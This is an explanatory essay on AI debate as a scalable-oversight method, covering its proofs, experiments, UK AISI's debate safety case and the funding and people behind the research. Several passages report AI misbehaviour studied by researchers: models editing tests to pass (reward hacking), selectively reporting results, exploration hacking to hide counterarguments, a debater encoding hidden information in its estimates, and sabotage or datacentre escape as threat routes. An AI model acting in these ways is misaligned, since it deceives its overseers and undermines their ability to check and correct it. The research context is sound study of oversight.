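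Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of a large number into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of the ten claims is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob can say exactly that, which makes each claim 90% likely to be true. In a simplified version with one round, Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gets

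0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Under the older rules, Bob would have had to pick the false claim himself, and Alice would have won nine times out of ten.

The cost falls on honest arguments that depend on every part being true. Bob can cast a little doubt on each part, and Alice may be unable to show that he is wrong by much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) therefore require an honest argument to be stable. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

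P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Take the claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. If the claim were instead that all of 99 studies find it effective, one bad study would be enough, and ρ would be 99.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so instability reduces its usefulness but not its safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that software could check mathematical proofs, which are often unstable, while debate handles claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

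Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no practical way to find it, because the construction uses correct answers that may take exponential computation to obtain. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each split. The factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten. A simpler strategy might be enough, but the theorem guarantees little for arguments with many parts.

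An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. The July 2026 revision credits three of the authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, with finding and fixing the error.

### A guarantee for every question

The same three theorists and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into parts and states an answer for each. Bob checks how easily mistakes in the parts could change her conclusion. If the conclusion is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, favoring the parts that matter more, and the debate continues until it reaches something a person can judge directly.

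One of their examples is a claim that is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it. Suppose Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of these at random, even if he can't tell which papers she got wrong. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob can reject the argument for that reason.

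When Alice is lying, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following the lie at each level, so he has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of following it through all d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64. A lie would then have less than a 1% chance of surviving 300 debates, while checking everything would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, separate claims.

This holds for each question rather than on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the strategy Bob needs depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but ran no experiments.

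The new protocol covers the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can work with substantially fewer human judgments if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. All earlier theory of debate relied on this assumption, so they think further progress will require relaxing it.

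This is close to what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020, since Bob checks at random, and this works because a false conclusion requires many errors. Theorists have since worked out which arguments debate can handle efficiently and changed the rules so that an obfuscated argument loses instead of winning, though they have not eliminated the obfuscated arguments problem. This work improves safety, but debate now covers much less than it seemed to under the 2018 theorem.

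None of this controls what else a debater communicates while the debate reaches a correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses the version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for varying human judgments. Because the protocol tolerates small errors in the probability estimates of one debater, Alice, she can adjust them slightly to convey information unrelated to the question and still win. The amount of information she conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Extra checks across rounds can limit this particular tactic.

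### Did the theorists need language models?

New theorems about debate didn't depend on capable language models, because their proofs represent the debaters as abstract computers and human judgment as a source of answers to yes-or-no questions. Google DeepMind published a version of one of the doubly-efficient theorems that proof-checking software can verify. Theorists were studying competing provers by the 1990s, and Barnes and Christiano had added cross-examination to the theory of debate by 2020, before language models could debate well.

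Much of the mathematics was also available earlier. The measure of sensitivity behind the 2026 protocol comes from work on query complexity unrelated to AI, and Li and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it. Language models may have given researchers a reason to be interested rather than new tools. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) begin with what these models can now do and how hard their work is to judge. But Irving and Brown-Cohen were also both working at Google DeepMind by then, so we can't use the dates to separate the influence of the models from that of the people.

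The experiments didn't depend on the new theory. Parrish and colleagues ran their reading experiments in 2022, before doubly-efficient debate appeared. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) cite the later studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues as evidence that debate works, but neither study tested the new protocol.

Experiments do not yet match the theory. In theory, the advantage comes from following an argument down through several levels, but Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening message. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) do offer advice for training experiments, such as letting the critic say roughly where an error might be instead of requiring it to find the error.

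### When evaluators became the limit

Since 2018, training on human feedback has become an ordinary part of building language models. When people can't tell which of a model's answers is better, the training may reward the wrong one. A company then has a worse product as well as a safety problem. Using another model as the judge doesn't remove the difficulty, as Kenton and colleagues (2026) showed when they observed reward hacking.

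Several researchers say they work on debate because of the limits of human feedback. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) write that people have a limited ability to give feedback on long records of reasoning and action. Bowman said in his 2023 talk that he hoped people would rely on a model's answer only once they fully understood why it was correct.

Li and colleagues write that recent progress has come partly from tasks that software can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code with automated tests, but that many other tasks have no automatic score. In their example, an AI agent carrying out a social science study might calculate hundreds of statistics about different groups and report only the most surprising, and even an expert could miss the omission. They add that coding systems sometimes learn to edit the tests instead of solving the problem, and that in some cases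 this dishonesty has spread to unrelated tasks.

The examples have moved closer to work that developers already give to AI systems. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues used economic policy and the security of large computer networks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used contracts in 2024 and large software changes in 2025. This suggests that the problem has become more pressing, but an introduction also has to persuade readers that the research matters, so the examples may not show why the researchers became interested in the problem.

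The motive is not new either. A version of it appears in all three 2018 papers, and Barnes and Christiano repeated it in 2020. Researchers already had this motive when little was being published, so it can't by itself explain why publication increased.

OpenAI published its main paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions with human feedback in 2022, the same year as the first debate experiments on QuALITY and OpenAI's work on model-written critiques. Demand created by feedback training could have encouraged the research on debate and critiques that year, but it can't explain Ought's experiments or OpenAI's human debates, which began in 2019.

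Stronger evidence would be a developer using something like debate because its ordinary training required it. Li and colleagues point to one example, the mathematics model DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025). During its training, one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism. This suggests that a need for better evaluation can lead developers towards similar methods, though one case is little evidence of why academics and safety researchers returned to debate.

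### A list of things to prove and to test

In May 2025, the alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched a safety case to work out what else would have to be true for debate to make a system safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

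In the sketch, an AI company uses a system to help with its research. One copy answers questions from staff but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours, and produces something like a research paper that would have taken people one or two weeks. The company then resets the datacentre. The sketch depends on four claims, in which ε is the share of cases where the system makes a mistake.

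| Claim | Needed from theory | Needed from experiments or expert checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate nearly as well as possible | Proof that good strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power | Evidence that training has converged and that the debaters haven't avoided winning strategies |
| Debating that well keeps mistakes to at most ε | Proof that debate closely matches a full examination of the arguments | Tests of whether human judges make systematic errors |
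| The error rate stays below ε in use | A bound that continued training can maintain | Checks that the company has set up continued training correctly |
| Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | A calculation of how many bad actions to expect | Expert analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

The second claim shows most clearly how the work is divided between theory and experiment. Nobody can check the system's answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and consults simulated human judges on each. Theorists have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers using far fewer resources, while experiments have to help establish whether the imaginary process would reach the truth.

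Human input might not be good enough. People know some things only from seeing many examples, and can't justify them step by step. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out over many debates, but shared biases won't. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. The theorems take human judgment as given, so they can't provide that input.

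The first claim has a gap that better debate rules can't close. A system might deliberately avoid a winning strategy, such as a counterargument it doesn't want people to know about, so that training never reinforces it. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and says it doesn't yet know how to rule it out. It has a hunch that this is the main way training could go wrong, but it left the evidence box for that hunch blank. It also left the box for stability blank, because it didn't know how to show that small errors wouldn't change the answers.

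The last two claims hold only where a few mistakes do little damage. If the agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, it will take one bad action on average. That may be tolerable if serious sabotage requires many bad actions, but not if one is enough or if separate runs can coordinate.

The paper version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the argument as "not strong with current techniques". UK AISI also wrote the sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind before the paper on that protocol came out and before its authors corrected the main theorem, which illustrates that a proof can be weaker support than it looks when few people have checked it.

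The list has still helped people judge later results. UK AISI hoped for a protocol that didn't require stability, but Li and colleagues' lower bound rules out an efficient one for problems with no stable way of splitting them up, unless theorists relax the black-box assumption. Another of UK AISI's ideas, turning an unstable calculation into a stable one that gives the same answers, remains open.

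*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. Engineers in older industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly used them to justify a finished system at deployment. The criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because UK AISI wrote it before the system existed and used it to choose research. But UK AISI started from debate and considered what else would be needed, instead of starting from the hazards. The sketch lists three ways the agent could do harm (sabotaging research, sending out malicious code or escaping from the datacentre) but works through only the first.

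The sketch came about three years after the first QuALITY debate experiments, so it can't have started the revival. It influenced later work by becoming the basis of the alignment section of UK AISI's research agenda.

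## Did the revivals depend on the original authors and their employers?

Irving, who had proposed debate in 2018, had been at UK AISI for about a year when its alignment team published the safety case sketch based on debate. The explanation that the proposals came back because their authors had reached positions from which they could revive them fits the theory of debate and the institute's agenda fairly well, but not the experiments.

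An author can contribute to a revival as the originator, by publishing the idea, or as a sponsor, by hiring people to work on it or getting an organisation to prioritise it. The author's employer may also act as a host by supplying models, computers and staff. Research might depend on any one of these roles without depending on the others.

### Where the authors went

Irving joined OpenAI in 2017. In a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled that Christiano was already writing down ways to align AI systems by having language models split up their reasoning. Irving led OpenAI's Reflection Team and later DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. In April 2024 he joined UK AISI, where he was chief scientist. In 2026 he co-founded a nonprofit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution.

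Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works mainly on theory. In 2024 Quanta Magazine described him as head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and is still its chief executive. Leike, who was first author on the recursive reward modelling paper, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic in 2024.

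| Years | Irving | Christiano | Amodei | Debate experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | OpenAI, then DeepMind | OpenAI | OpenAI | Barnes and colleagues (OpenAI) |
| 2022 | DeepMind | Alignment Research Center | Anthropic | Parrish and colleagues, two studies (NYU and Stony Brook University) |
| 2023 | DeepMind | Alignment Research Center | Anthropic | Michael and colleagues (NYU, Cohere and Anthropic) |
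| 2024 | UK AISI from April | US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic | Khan and colleagues (University College London, Anthropic and others); Kenton and colleagues (Google DeepMind); Arnesen and colleagues (NYU) |

These moves may explain the quiet period better than they explain the revival. Irving had hired Beth Barnes to run OpenAI's human debates, and she was still there in April 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed her about that work. But by the end of that year, all three of the debate paper's authors had left OpenAI.

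At DeepMind, Irving was working on components he thought debate would need, including GopherCite, a system that supports its answers with quotations. He told Filan (2022) that a debate has to end in facts the judge can check, and that there aren't many facts every human already knows. A model that can produce evidence makes more questions suitable for debate. Meanwhile, the NYU group ran its first experiments without such components, using human writers.

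### Who ran the experiments

None of Irving, Christiano and Amodei co-authored any study in the last three rows of the table or the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

Samuel Bowman is the last author of the QuALITY paper, both 2022 debate studies and the 2023 study with student debaters, and a co-author of Khan and colleagues' paper. Five of the seven people who wrote the first 2022 study had worked on QuALITY, so the group that tested debate was largely the group that had just built a suitable task. Ethan Perez, who also worked on that 2022 study, later worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. Michael and Rein, who helped lead the 2023 study, trained debaters with Arnesen the following year.

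Researchers revived experiments on debate without any of its originators as co-authors. This shows that such a revival doesn't always need the original authors to do the research, though they could still have helped in other ways.

People who proposed the other two ideas, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, did help develop them at OpenAI. Christiano and Leike co-wrote the company's 2021 paper on summarising books, and Leike co-wrote its 2022 paper on models that criticise summaries. Amodei is also listed as an author on Anthropic's 2022 sandwiching paper, along with dozens of his employees, but that experiment tested conversation with a model rather than debate.

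### How the idea reached other groups

In his 2023 talk, Bowman called his research agenda a "fork" of older ideas, using the software term for a copy that other people develop in their own direction. He gave particular credit to the 2018 debate paper and also credited later work by Irving, Askell, Barnes and Hubinger, but his group changed the method.

Bowman wanted the judge to settle on an answer only after seeing a complete and satisfactory case for it, rather than a single path through a longer argument. If neither debater made such a case, the judge should stay at 50%, even if one had clearly argued better. He accepted that many debates would end without a verdict, as long as the verdicts judges did reach were right. He also acknowledged that this version can't handle questions whose simplest correct argument is too complex for any human judge. Covering those questions was the most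 ambitious part of the 2018 proposal, and the group had given it up and kept a part it could test.

After that, later groups could build on earlier studies directly. Parrish and colleagues released 2,944 arguments about 112 passages, half of which defended wrong answers. Michael and colleagues released the code for their debate website and a set of transcripts meant for training models, which Arnesen and colleagues used. Khan and colleagues followed Michael and colleagues in hiding the story from the judge.

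The idea also spread through personal connections. Bowman worked at NYU and Anthropic. At Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan led the first attempts to train language models as debaters, and Tamera Lanham helped write up the agenda. Two of the researchers who led Khan and colleagues' paper came through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. The programme let people join the research without having worked with any of the 2018 authors.

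The early experiments may have depended more on Bowman than on any originator. Few other groups were testing debate in 2022, and his group had the task, the staff and the interest. It's hard to tell whether someone else would have started soon afterwards. Later studies done without him don't answer this, because his group had already published its methods.

### Could the originators have helped informally?

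Author lists don't show informal influence. A senior researcher can suggest an experiment, warn a student against a bad design or recommend someone for a job, and none of this has to appear in the paper.

Irving certainly had opportunities to influence the later work on debate. Perez was first author and Irving last author on a DeepMind paper about using one language model to provoke bad behaviour in another, and Perez also worked on the first 2022 debate study. Kenton had written a paper with Irving in 2021. One of Kenton's co-authors on the nine-task comparison, Jonah Brown-Cohen, had developed doubly-efficient debate with Irving. The comparison came out in July 2024, about three months after Irving started at UK AISI, so he may have discussed it with the team while he was still at DeepMind.

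Other evidence suggests that Irving had little influence on the NYU experiments. The acknowledgements in the first of the 2022 papers list funders but no individual advisers. When Filan asked him that July what remained to be done on debate, Irving said that some people had been probing it and named Barnes and Christiano. He did not mention the NYU experiment, which had come out three months earlier. This evidence is weak, since people forget things in interviews and acknowledgements are often incomplete.

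In a later online discussion of obfuscated arguments, the problem that Barnes's human debates had uncovered, Irving complained that follow-up experiments on scalable oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He also thought that Barnes's experiments had set a higher standard for success than some of the later ones. Most later studies tested whether debate raised average accuracy, and a method can do that while still failing badly against one kind of dishonest argument.

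If Irving had closely guided the later experiments, they would probably have looked more like Barnes's. His absence seems to have affected which questions researchers asked more than whether they did the research. Informal advice may have improved some of these studies, but nothing in the record suggests that any would have stopped without it.

### Did the research need an AI company?

The employers' role as hosts is easier to assess, because it's usually clear whose models and staff a study used. A university could host the 2022 studies and the 2023 study, which used GPT-4 through OpenAI's ordinary developer API.

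Training models to debate was harder outside a company. The 2023 project led by Radhakrishnan retrained Anthropic's Claude 2 both to argue and to judge, and outsiders could not have retrained that model in the same way. Hosting the work at Anthropic therefore mattered for about a year, until Arnesen and colleagues did similar work at NYU with an open model. Companies still had to build the models, but they would have done so even if they had no interest in debate.

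There is little evidence that Amodei sponsored Khan and colleagues' study, beyond the fact that he runs Anthropic and Quanta Magazine attributes the study to the company. In his 2023 talk, Bowman credited Amodei with the 2018 paper and other people with the current projects.

What Irving told 80,000 Hours also suggests that Amodei had less reason to push debate. Irving said that in 2018 or 2019 Amodei already expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving distrusted this because all the training would take place at or below human level, and the model might behave differently above that level. Someone who shares Amodei's expectation has less need for a method of judging arguments that people can't follow. However, this is Irving's memory of a disagreement several years old, and Anthropic did give its staff time to work on debate.

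### The theory stayed closer to its authors

In the theory of debate, by contrast, the main results from 2018 to 2025 all had at least one of the originators as an author. Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote the original complexity argument in 2018. Christiano and Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Irving also co-wrote the work on the doubly-efficient protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented as a development of the 2018 paper, and the work on prover-estimator debate in 2025.

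Irving has given a reason why theory might need a sponsor more than experiments do. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory of alignment because experiments have served them so well. Their researchers have learned from decades of machine learning that trying things works, and they are often rewarded for it. A theorist in such a company would need someone senior who thinks proofs are worth the time. Irving was well placed to be that person for Brown-Cohen and Piliouras at DeepMind, though how much he did for them is a guess. He also has an interest in promoting this explanation, since his new organisation is raising money to do the theory he says the companies neglect.

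By 2026, theorists had started to work on debate without Irving. Li and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the 2018 paper, published a protocol that year. Irving's involvement may therefore have been necessary for theorists to return to debate when they did, but not for them to continue once others knew the problems well enough to improve on his solutions.

### How debate became a government research agenda

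Irving did not join the British government to work on debate. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that AI safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, so society would need time, and governments could help companies coordinate to provide it. He also thought that senior technical people close to policy were even scarcer than safety researchers in companies. Safety research at AI companies had made him uneasy too, because it speeds up AI in general as well as making it safer. He consulted many people, and all but one recommended the institute.

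His account shows how much freedom he had, though it doesn't mention debate. When he was considering the job, most of the institute's technical staff were testing models for dangerous abilities and testing their safeguards. He asked what he would do if other people were already doing that work. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. By the time he published the account, he was spending most of his time on safety cases for loss of control, which are arguments that an AI system won't escape human direction.

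In May 2025 the institute's alignment team published its plan, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, which combined this interest with his older one. The team would take a promising proposal, sketch the safety case it would need to support, and look for the gaps. It would then restate the gaps as problems in established fields such as complexity theory, and find and fund experts who had never worked on alignment. The team would start with honesty, using scalable oversight to train honest systems. Its worked example was debate.

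According to the plan, honesty should come first because a deceptive system could hide what its supervisors most need to know, while people could ask an honest one whether a proposed action would cause harm. This reasoning doesn't necessarily favour starting with debate. The plan describes two other research programmes as having roughly the same target, one at Christiano's former centre and one led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A team with a different chief scientist could have accepted the same reasoning and started with either programme. The team most likely chose debate because Irving was there, although his colleagues helped make the choice.

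The choice affected what other people worked on. The plan's open problems include testing prover-estimator debate with people and with current models, building a dataset to show whether obfuscated arguments appear when AI systems debate, and testing whether small changes to a system's statements alter the outcome. Most of the earlier experiments had not addressed these questions, and at least one of the questions matches Irving's complaint about those experiments. The plan estimates that the number of alignment theorists could grow tenfold without exhausting the problems researchers have already stated.

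Its influence extended beyond people who believe in debate. One reader commented that he didn't expect debate to work but was glad it still led to problems worth solving. Someone replied, agreeing that it was important for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. By October 2025 Irving was recruiting for a wider range of approaches. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau and others' write-up of his talk that month, describes scalable oversight as insufficient by itself. A model trained through debate might learn too slowly or find shortcuts, and researchers may have to look inside it to notice. The institute's funding programme, the Alignment Project, was therefore backing many unrelated lines of research.

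The institute came too late to start the revival, but it sponsored work on debate and had the job of recruiting outsiders, which no company or university group had done on that scale. Without Irving, the British government would probably still have funded some alignment research, but there is little reason to think so much of it would have started from debate.

### From the institute to Resolution

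Irving told 80,000 Hours that he left the institute because the San Francisco Bay Area suited his partner better than London. Several researchers from its alignment team joined him at the new organisation, along with members of Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They launched it as Sequent, but Irving explained online that they renamed it Resolution two weeks later, after finding that a friend of his had recently started a company also called Sequent.

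Resolution plans to work on scalable oversight, which includes debate, as well as learning theory, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and "personas", the clusters of related traits that models pick up from human writing. Irving expects the eventual solution to combine several of these. He also wants AI systems to do much of the theoretical work, because software can check a proof more reliably than it can judge whether an experiment was well designed. Irving has backed debate for longer than anyone else, but he now treats it as part of one approach among several, so further work on it will probably depend less on him than the theory did between 2023 and 2025.

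Irving doubts that individual researchers are as hard to replace as they think. He told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers often stay at AI companies because they believe nobody else would pursue their agenda. He thinks many of them should leave for governments or nonprofits, since the company would probably pick up some of their work. His own departure from DeepMind in 2024 supports this. Kenton and colleagues then published their nine-task comparison and, two years later, trained debaters against a weaker judge, while Brown-Cohen continued to work on the theory.

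## Did new funding start the revivals or enlarge them?

By 2026, a fund led by the British government had £27 million for alignment projects, and Irving's new organisation had a $160 million grant. Neither existed when experiments on debate resumed in 2022, so they can only have enlarged the revival. General funding, which pays researchers without specifying a method, is harder to rule out as a cause of its start because some of it was available throughout.

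| Date | Debate research | New funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's human debates | |
| April 2022 | First NYU experiment | |
| Late 2023 | NYU study with students and GPT-4 | $10 million from OpenAI and Eric Schmidt |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues; Arnesen and colleagues | |
| 2025 | Prover-estimator debate | Alignment Project opens with £15 million |
| 2026 | Debate training against a weaker judge; new theory | Alignment Project reaches £27 million; $160 million for Resolution |

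It is unlikely that researchers began the revivals because they expected funding, since the first NYU experiment came out 20 months before OpenAI announced its grants and more than three years before the Alignment Project opened.

### Earlier grants

OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, announced their grants on 14 December 2023 and set a deadline of 18 February, according to *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. OpenAI's announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered academic labs, nonprofits and individuals between $100,000 and $2 million each. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. In the forum discussion *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a contributor wrote that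 at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation.

OpenAI listed scalable oversight among the topics it wanted to fund and described it as using AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Debate fits that description, but the announcement didn't name debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling.

OpenAI promised grant decisions within four weeks of the deadline, by about mid-March 2024. Khan and colleagues had published their debate results by then, and Kenton and colleagues were working at Google DeepMind, which had its own funding. Of the three debate experiments from 2024, the one by Arnesen and colleagues is the most likely to have been helped by a grant, but it continued a project NYU had started well before the grants.

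The grants may have done more for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. OpenAI listed it first among the grant topics in the same month that Burns and colleagues published the idea, and Burns is credited on the grant announcement. The method's simplicity helped it spread, but funding for it became available at the same time, so the dates don't show how much each contributed. Checking how many later papers came from grant recipients would help.

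Leike and Saunders are also credited on the announcement. Leike had proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018, so an original author helped direct money towards other people's research.

Most other funders didn't single out the old proposals. Open Philanthropy gave around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to an estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Transformer is a news publication that gets most of its own funding from Open Philanthropy.) One Open Philanthropy grant, to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, is close to the theory of debate, though its title doesn't mention debate.

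Adding up all the money for AI safety would greatly overstate what was available for debate, because some programmes funded work on other problems. The AI Safety Fund asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients, including one with a project on oversight of networks of AI agents. UK AISI opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000, mainly for security problems such as misuse and attacks on AI systems.

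UK AISI's *Grants* asks Challenge Fund applicants to propose research that would not happen without the money. Applicants' claims to meet this condition are weak evidence that a grant started the research, because they have an incentive to make them.

Open Philanthropy also influenced the research through an idea. Cotra was working there when she published her proposal for sandwiching in 2021, and Anthropic then ran and paid for the best-known experiment, using its own staff and model.

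### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, an international fund led by UK AISI, opened in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. New partners had brought the total to £27 million by February 2026, when UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards. Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries had submitted more than 800 applications. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after expert review. About one application in thirteen succeeded, and the £27 million averages roughly £450,000 per project.

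OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the total, enough for about twelve projects at the average award. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that its grant did not influence the selection and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. The money clearly enlarged research here, since the applicants had already written their proposals and were waiting for funding.

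Many of the alignment questions in UK AISI's original call for proposals were about scalable oversight and debate. UK AISI said this reflected what its own team and collaborators had worked on, and that applicants shouldn't read it as a sign of priority. Even so, a detailed list of open problems makes it easier to write an application, particularly for someone new to the field.

The fund's advisers may also have been sympathetic to this kind of theory. In statements on UK AISI's website for the fund, two of the seven, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, endorsed the search for provable guarantees. But proofs are useful in many parts of alignment, and other advisers came from psychology and machine learning.

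The projects that received money cover a much wider range than debate. UK AISI described three as examples:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules, incentives and information could help people control AI systems.
- Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

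LawZero's project is the closest to debate, because its two components communicate in ordinary language and one checks the other's claims. However, the checker doesn't have to argue for a rival answer.

Recipients have described three other projects, none of them on debate either. Amii (2026), a Canadian research institute, reported two awards of $165,000 for a year's work, one on correcting bad behaviour while a model is in use and the other on measuring rare failures. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen received enough to support five researchers for two years to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Six projects out of 60 are too few to estimate debate's share, particularly since UK AISI picked its three to show variety, but they do show that the £27 million can't all be counted as money for debate.

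The fund's future is uncertain. When the British government announced the awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Most research groups can't offer multi-year jobs with funding from a single round.

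### One paper the fund supported

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges support from the Alignment Project and the US National Science Foundation. Co-author Ron Rothblum also received money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder that backs the Alignment Project.

Debate assumes that one of the two AI systems argues for the right answer, but supervisors may need help most when they can't trust any system. Guan and colleagues remove this assumption. They use only one system, the prover, and let its checker, a person or program, return it to an earlier state, much as a player reloads a saved game.

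One of their examples is a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. Suppose its conclusion about one law rests on a million small judgments of the kind a human expert could make. A simplified version of the method has four steps:

1. The prover completes a record of all million judgments but doesn't send it.
2. The checker saves the prover's state at that moment.
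3. The checker asks for one judgment, chosen at random, and has the expert confirm it.
4. The checker restores the saved state and asks for another.

A dishonest prover that remembered earlier questions could adjust each new answer to fit them. After a restore it can't remember them, so it has to answer each question as if it were the only one. The checker uses the same technique to test whether the recorded judgments lead to the stated conclusion.

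As with the later versions of debate, this works only if a few wrong judgments can't change the result. Let ε be the share of judgments that can change without affecting the conclusion. A false conclusion then needs more than that share to be wrong, and the chance that t random checks miss all the errors is at most

(1 − ε)ᵗ

If ε is 0.3, the chance that 80 checks miss them all is less than one in a trillion, whether the record contains a thousand judgments or a million.

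The experiment reused the judge design from the 2018 pixel experiment. Guan and colleagues had a program collect the judge's verdicts on up to 67 million sets of six pixels from the same image and report whether most verdicts favoured a given digit. The checker needed about 80 verdicts to verify the largest results.

The saving is less impressive than it sounds because, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, anyone can estimate a majority by sampling about 80 verdicts directly, without a prover. The method would be useful for more complicated calculations, which they didn't test. They also selected images with robust results, and their guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere the checker doesn't reset.

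It isn't clear how much the Alignment Project contributed to the paper. The paper came out months after the fund announced its awards, so the money could have made it possible. But the researchers also had other funding, and they built on protocols that already worked with a single prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) sets out such protocols, in which the checker's work grows with the depth of the calculation. The paper's acknowledgement establishes that the fund helped pay for the work. Dates alone can't establish this for other theory from 2026, such as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026).

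UK AISI also influenced the paper through an idea that researchers could have used without funding. Guan and colleagues cite its view that a proof about oversight is relevant to AI safety only if it holds when human judgment is a black box, and they designed their method to meet that condition.

This matches UK AISI's plan to recruit specialists from established fields. However, these specialists worked on an alternative to debate, so their paper belongs to the wider growth of scalable oversight. Counting it as part of debate's revival would overstate the fund's effect on that revival.

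### The grant to Resolution

In 2026 Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, awarded $160 million to Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving co-founded. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The base grant includes a small budget for Resolution to pass on to other alignment researchers and to services they share. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now.

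The grant is about thirteen times what Transformer estimated Open Philanthropy gave to technical alignment and oversight in 2024, and more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. The negotiations took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

Very little of this money can be counted as funding for debate. Resolution describes a portfolio of interacting research areas and doesn't say how much each will get. Debate falls under scalable oversight, one of those areas. The money will also pay for salaries well above those usual in nonprofits and universities, and for computing, though not for large training runs.

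Resolution argues that it should be funded because the best AI models can now make real contributions to theory, so a well-funded group could automate part of the work. If Coefficient Giving accepted that argument, the grant was partly a result of more capable models and shouldn't count as an independent cause of whatever research follows. Irving's reputation and the team he brought from UK AISI probably also helped Resolution get the grant.

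Resolution also expects much more philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's IPO. That money could greatly expand this kind of research, but it would come several years after the experiments restarted.

### What companies spent

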